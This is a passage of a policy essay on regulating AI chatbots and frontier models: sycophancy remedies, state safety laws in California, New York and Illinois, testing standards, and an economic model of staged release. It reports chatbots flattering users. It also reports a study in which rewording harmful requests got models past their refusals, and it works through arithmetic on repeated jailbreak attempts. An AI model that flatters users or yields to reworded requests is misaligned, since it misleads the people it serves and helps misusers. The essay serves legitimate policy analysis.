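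A complete ban on companion chatbots for minors is harder to justify on present evidence. It would prevent harmful relationships, but it would also remove any comfort that lonely children get from the chatbots, and some children would move to general assistants or lie about their age. Session limits and default parental controls would be easier to adjust as evidence arrives. If states adopt different rules, researchers could also compare the results, as Cohen and Einav did with seat belt laws.

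For adults, a default is a better remedy for sycophancy than a mandate. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode designed for long-term well-being, in which users can ask the chatbot to act as a coach and can overrule its objections. Such a mode would help people who already want criticism, much as optional belts protected the minority of Ford buyers who ordered them. Franker advice would reach more people if chatbots gave it by default on questions about conflicts and major decisions, and users who wanted only encouragement could still ask for it.

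Such a default can still be warm. In the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues rewrote replies in the tone of a close friend, and this made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. A company might therefore keep the warmth that GPT-4o's users missed while changing the advice. This may take care, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

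A legal limit on how much chatbots agree with their users would be much harder to write. A regulator would have to decide which opinions, grievances and life choices deserve support, and in the United States such a rule would raise serious questions about free speech. A company could also pass a crude test by making its chatbot contradict everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader avoids this problem by first judging whether the user's claim is sound, and it matched human judgments on about 92 percent of examples. The grader is accurate enough to compare models and publish the results, which would narrow the information gap, but it makes too many errors to justify fining a company over individual replies.

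## Frontier AI models and risks to the public

A chatbot that flatters its user can hurt her and the people close to her, but the worst harms that legislators fear from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would fall mostly on people who didn't buy them. New York's AI safety law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

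An engineered disease or a cyberattack that cuts power to a hospital can harm people who never used the AI model involved. In a hypothetical example, releasing a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected loss is $100 million, or 1.25 cents for each of 8 billion people. If the model has 100 million customers, their share is $1.25 million. Spending $10 million on a safeguard that removed the risk would be worthwhile for the world as a whole, but not for the customers if they had to pay for it themselves. They might not pay even $1.25 million, because a customer who switches to a safer model is still exposed to what other people do with the dangerous one.

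Experts disagree about how likely such disasters are. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who like Hinton have won computing's Turing Award, think the fears are overblown. The earlier example shows only that customers would pay too little to prevent a disaster, whatever its probability.

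### What customers reward

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Adopters include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), companies like these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

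These companies were not necessarily careless. A firm that uses a model to sort customer complaints may reasonably judge that the model can do little harm in that job. The danger to outsiders comes from other people who have the same files and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot take the files back. A travel company gains almost nothing by paying more for a model that would also refuse to help a terrorist.

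Business customers value some kinds of safety, as Daniela Amodei says, because they lose money when an AI agent deletes their data or gives their customers false information. OpenAI requires its own staff to run its coding agent in a restricted environment for much the same reason.

There is little direct evidence of what buyers would pay for a safer AI model. Economists could estimate demand for airbags by comparing cars from consecutive model years, but a new AI model usually differs from its predecessor in ability, speed and price as well as safety, so it is hard to tell from its sales how much buyers value safety alone.

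### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, be able to shut the model down, assess its risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits. Most importantly, *SB 1047* would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

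Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, resisted the bill, Gluck reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Opponents warned that compliance costs would favour the largest companies and that fear of liability would stop developers from sharing their models openly. The first warning was less convincing than the second, since few startups could spend $100 million on training a model. Openly shared models did pose a liability problem, because a developer cannot shut down a model that strangers have already downloaded. The bill partly addressed this problem by requiring a shutdown capability only for models the company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

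Some opponents said developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the bill at that stage required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Brookings thinks the misreading probably helped persuade legislators to replace the phrase with "reasonable care".

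Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law aimed at the largest models could give people a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used to make critical decisions or in a high-risk setting.

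His second objection makes sense for a model that helps doctors or judges, where the setting determines how much harm a mistake can do. It applies less well to weapons, because someone seeking help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot. The first objection identifies a real gap, but it also supports covering more models. The cost threshold would also have weakened over time, because as computing became cheaper, a model of the same size would eventually have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the law.

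Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### Three state laws

In the expert report that Newsom requested after the veto, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on particular bills. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

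SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

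SB 53 still selects models by size, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed it despite his objection to regulating by size. A rough threshold is easier to defend in a disclosure law because a company with a harmless model would spend only some staff time publishing a plan, whereas it could lose a lot of money if it had to keep the model off the market.

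New York's legislature at first went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature on changes, which she signed in March 2026.

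The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's and no longer contains the ban. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York is stricter than California in some respects, requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further disclosure rules.

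Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that, unlike the other two laws, SB 315 requires an annual audit of each large developer's compliance by an independent third party. The audits begin in 2028.

| | Publish a safety plan | Report incidents | Independent audit | No release at unreasonable risk |
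|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Plans, reports and audits

None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that neither of those two laws requires specific tests. A company must follow its own plan, but it decides what to promise in that plan. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that gives a novice useful help in making a pathogen, and another promises only to consider its test results before release. If both then release models that give such help, the first has broken the law and the second may not have,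 which gives companies a reason to promise less.

Publishing the plans can have the opposite effect, because customers, journalists and courts can compare them. It also makes a broken promise easier to punish. Arbel recalls that OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to a safety team and later gave the team only 1 to 2 percent. Outsiders could not check this promise, unlike the carmakers' braking pledge. If the company had made it in a framework under SB 53, the state could have sued.

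Incident reports could help regulators learn from near misses, but the definitions of an incident exclude many of them. The amended New York law counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The 2025 version also covered thefts that clearly increased the risk of critical harm. In Congress, *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Representative Lori Trahan, would count unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights even if nobody got hurt.

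An audit makes it harder for a company to publish a good plan and ignore it. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from asking companies to document their procedures to asking them to show that the procedures work as intended. But a company with a weak plan can still pass an audit that only checks whether it followed the plan.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Illinois allows up to $3 million per violation.

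These laws probably change less at the leading companies than their length suggests. New York's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. Like the stability control rule, the laws mainly require what the industry was already doing. They can still make companies publish a plan when they otherwise wouldn't have, and stop others from quietly abandoning theirs.

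### Industry pressure and federal preemption

Companies have taken different sides. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Illinois legislators changed their bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified what an audit should include and how auditors must protect company secrets. A developer that already publishes a safety plan loses little from a law that makes its rivals publish one too, so its support is weak evidence that the law is demanding.

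Arbel describes an organised technology lobby that resists even light rules by comparing them to European regulation. Companies also complain that each state could impose different duties. Partly for that reason, Congress has considered preemption, or overriding state laws with a federal one. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

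Carmakers also prefer a single national rule, and in 1966 Congress replaced conflicting state standards with federal ones. The proposed ten-year ban would have suspended state AI rules without replacing them.

A bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

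### What a performance standard could test

A safety level is useful only if someone can measure it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI tests cannot yet measure safety the way crash tests do. Engineers understand the physics of a collision, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour to withstand a slower one. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes an AI model refuse a dangerous request, so a good score on one set of questions does not guarantee safe answers to slightly different ones.

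To demonstrate the problem, they took 160 harmful requests from an established safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 formats, changing details such as punctuation and capital letters but keeping the meaning. They gave every version to 11 models and had another AI model judge the 35,200 replies. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between formats, and for one it varied by about 20. Some models refused to explain how to smuggle drugs when the request was in one format but gave instructions when it was in another.

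The tested models were fairly small and had downloadable weights, so the results don't show how often the strongest models fail in this way. Chance also explains part of the variation. But for a typical model, about a quarter of the format pairs tested showed statistically significant differences, far more than chance alone would produce.

Crash tests guarantee less safety than the comparison implies, because airbags that helped cars pass them killed children in slower crashes. NHTSA responded by adding tests with child-sized dummies. An AI regulator could likewise test models in many formats and add new ones as people discover failures.

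Deliberate misuse is harder to test for because an attacker can keep trying. If each new wording has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past a model's safeguards, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63 percent chance of success. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1 percent lowers that chance to about 10 percent, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63 percent. An average score on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. A better standard would limit how often skilled testers can get past the safeguards in a fixed number of hours. Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a reason to have outsiders choose the test prompts and keep them secret.

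Some properties are easier to measure. Inspectors could time how long a company takes to shut down every copy of a model that it controls, or hire hackers to try to steal the weights. Failing either test would reveal a serious weakness, though passing both would not make the model itself safe.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating uses of AI without relying on benchmarks. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would need human oversight and audits of real results, while lower-risk uses would need clear warnings. But human oversight can fail. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted among an agent's requests. The proposal also does little about someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a weapon, because that person does not want to be supervised.

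Kevin Frazier's proposal for an AI testing body modelled on IIHS would avoid writing today's tests into law. But insurers pay for IIHS because they save money when cars crash less. They would have the same interest in preventing AI disasters only if they covered the losses, and they have reason to exclude losses large enough to bankrupt them. A public testing body might need government money or a fee on developers, like the fee that will fund New York's new office.

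Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object to judging safety by testing models alone. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common accuracy score, and the title echoes Ralph Nader's book.) They see safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who build and use it, and point out that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX had performed well in a military tanker, but it worked differently in the MAX, and nobody told the pilots about key differences. A healthcare model that used past spending to estimate how sick patients were underestimated the needs of Black patients, because they spent less on care for the same conditions.

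Kroll and colleagues want companies to give safety staff senior positions, make responsibilities traceable and investigate near misses. They also warn that audits and paperwork can become rituals that nobody has shown to reduce harm. The Illinois audits could help if auditors examine how a company makes decisions, but could become such a ritual if auditors only check that documents exist.

A whole-system review is better suited to accidents than to the disasters the state laws describe. Kroll and colleagues reject speculation about extreme risks from future AI and want to focus on systems already in use. But a careful company can release a model that helps a stranger build a weapon, so regulators would need to examine both how the company works and what its model can do.

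### A model of release under uncertainty

Guerreiro and colleagues used an economic model to study how a government should regulate AI when nobody knows how much harm it will do. In the model, a single developer decides whether to sell an AI product to *N* identical households. A customer will pay up to *v*, after allowing for any harm she expects to suffer from her own use. Each additional user causes an expected harm of *h* to every person in society, including the developer.

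The developer collects *v* from each customer and suffers only its own share of the harm, so without regulation it releases the product if *v* is at least *h*. Society gains only if *v* is at least (*N* + 1)*h*, the total harm to all *N* households and the developer.

Suppose there are 999 households, each customer will pay $100 for a product, and each additional user causes $1 of expected harm to every household and to the developer. The developer releases the product because it earns $100 per customer and loses only $1, even though each sale causes $1,000 of expected harm in total. Customers' fears about harm to others don't affect this decision, because refusing to buy would barely reduce each customer's own exposure.

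Economists usually propose charging the developer for the harm. If a court or tax office collected the full damages afterwards, a developer with the same beliefs as society would expect to pay $999 per customer and would not release the product. But developers may be more optimistic than society, and one that expected only 5 cents of harm per person would expect to pay about $50 per customer and would release it. Liability also fails if a disaster costs more than the company can pay.

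The government could instead tax the developer in advance for the harm the government expects. That can lead to the right decision about full release but works less well for a trial release. An optimistic developer expects good news from a trial and so tests the product on too many people. To correct for this, the government would have to set the tax according to the developer's true beliefs, but the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it was.

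Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that direct regulation in two stages works better. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release immediately. If not, it permits a trial of limited size and then uses the results to approve the product or withdraw it. The best trial size is:

**Trial size = *κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)), up to a maximum of *κ***

Here *κ* is the number of testers needed to be certain of learning something useful, and *α* determines how quickly the chance of learning rises with the number of testers. *Λ* measures the expected later benefit of learning relative to the net harm of exposing one more person now. With a million households, *κ* at 10,000, *α* at 0.5 and *Λ* at 0.01, the best trial has 2,500 people and a 50 percent chance of producing useful information. A developer that cared less about outsiders might set *Λ* at 0.016 and choose 6,400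 testers.

The same policy works when customers overlook harm to themselves, as some users of flattering chatbots may. They then pay more for the product than it is worth to them, which widens the gap between what the developer wants and what is good for society.

Regulators already use staged approval for driverless cars, which companies test in limited areas before expanding. No state AI law works this way. Even SB 1047 would have let the developer decide first whether a model was safe to release, and if the state disagreed, it could only sue. An optimistic developer might have released a dangerous model in good faith.

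The theory assumes that the regulator's estimate of the harm is right and that a company can withdraw a product after the trial, but these assumptions may not hold for frontier models. A company cannot withdraw an open-weight model, so the regulator would have to decide before anyone downloaded it. Trials may also miss rare disasters. If none of 10,000 testers misuses a model, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 misusers among 100 million customers. The economists therefore count red-teaming, in which experts search for dangerous behaviour, as a form of trial. They also acknowledge that large companies might gain influence over the regulator and that compliance costs could discourage innovation.

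### Rewards in place of penalties

Arbel's proposal to reward safety responds to the political resistance that weakened these bills. Legislators who will not restrict American companies may still agree to subsidise them. He also argues that subsidised research could identify which safety practices work, so that later laws could require them.

Arbel models his proposal partly on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had money, but the credit changed how they spent some of it, and regulators approved hundreds of new drugs in the following decades. Arbel thinks a credit for safety research could similarly influence where a laboratory assigns its next team of engineers.

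The government would have to distinguish safety research from work that only makes models more capable. Arbel admits that this is difficult, since models often score better on safety benchmarks just because they are more capable. He replies that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capability and would gain little by diverting a modest subsidy to it. But a company could claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway, and taxpayers would get no additional safety.

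His proposed tax credit for customers could affect foreign developers, since they would need a safety certificate for their American customers to receive it. He gives the example of a 10 percent credit. If a certified model cost $10 for a given amount of work and a Chinese open-weight model cost $2, the credit would lower the certified model's price only to $9. The credit would help most where certified and uncertified products already cost about the same.

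Arbel argues for prizes and public recognition by citing an American workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about half their industries' averages. This is weak evidence that the programme reduces injuries, because safe workplaces are most likely to qualify.

Government purchasing is a stronger incentive, but officials can use it to discourage restrictions as well as reward them. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

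Any company can also decline the rewards, which matters more for AI help with weapons than for car safety. If 95 percent of cars have automatic brakes, most drivers are less likely to hit the car ahead. But someone who wants help with a weapon can choose which model to ask, so they need only one capable model without safeguards.
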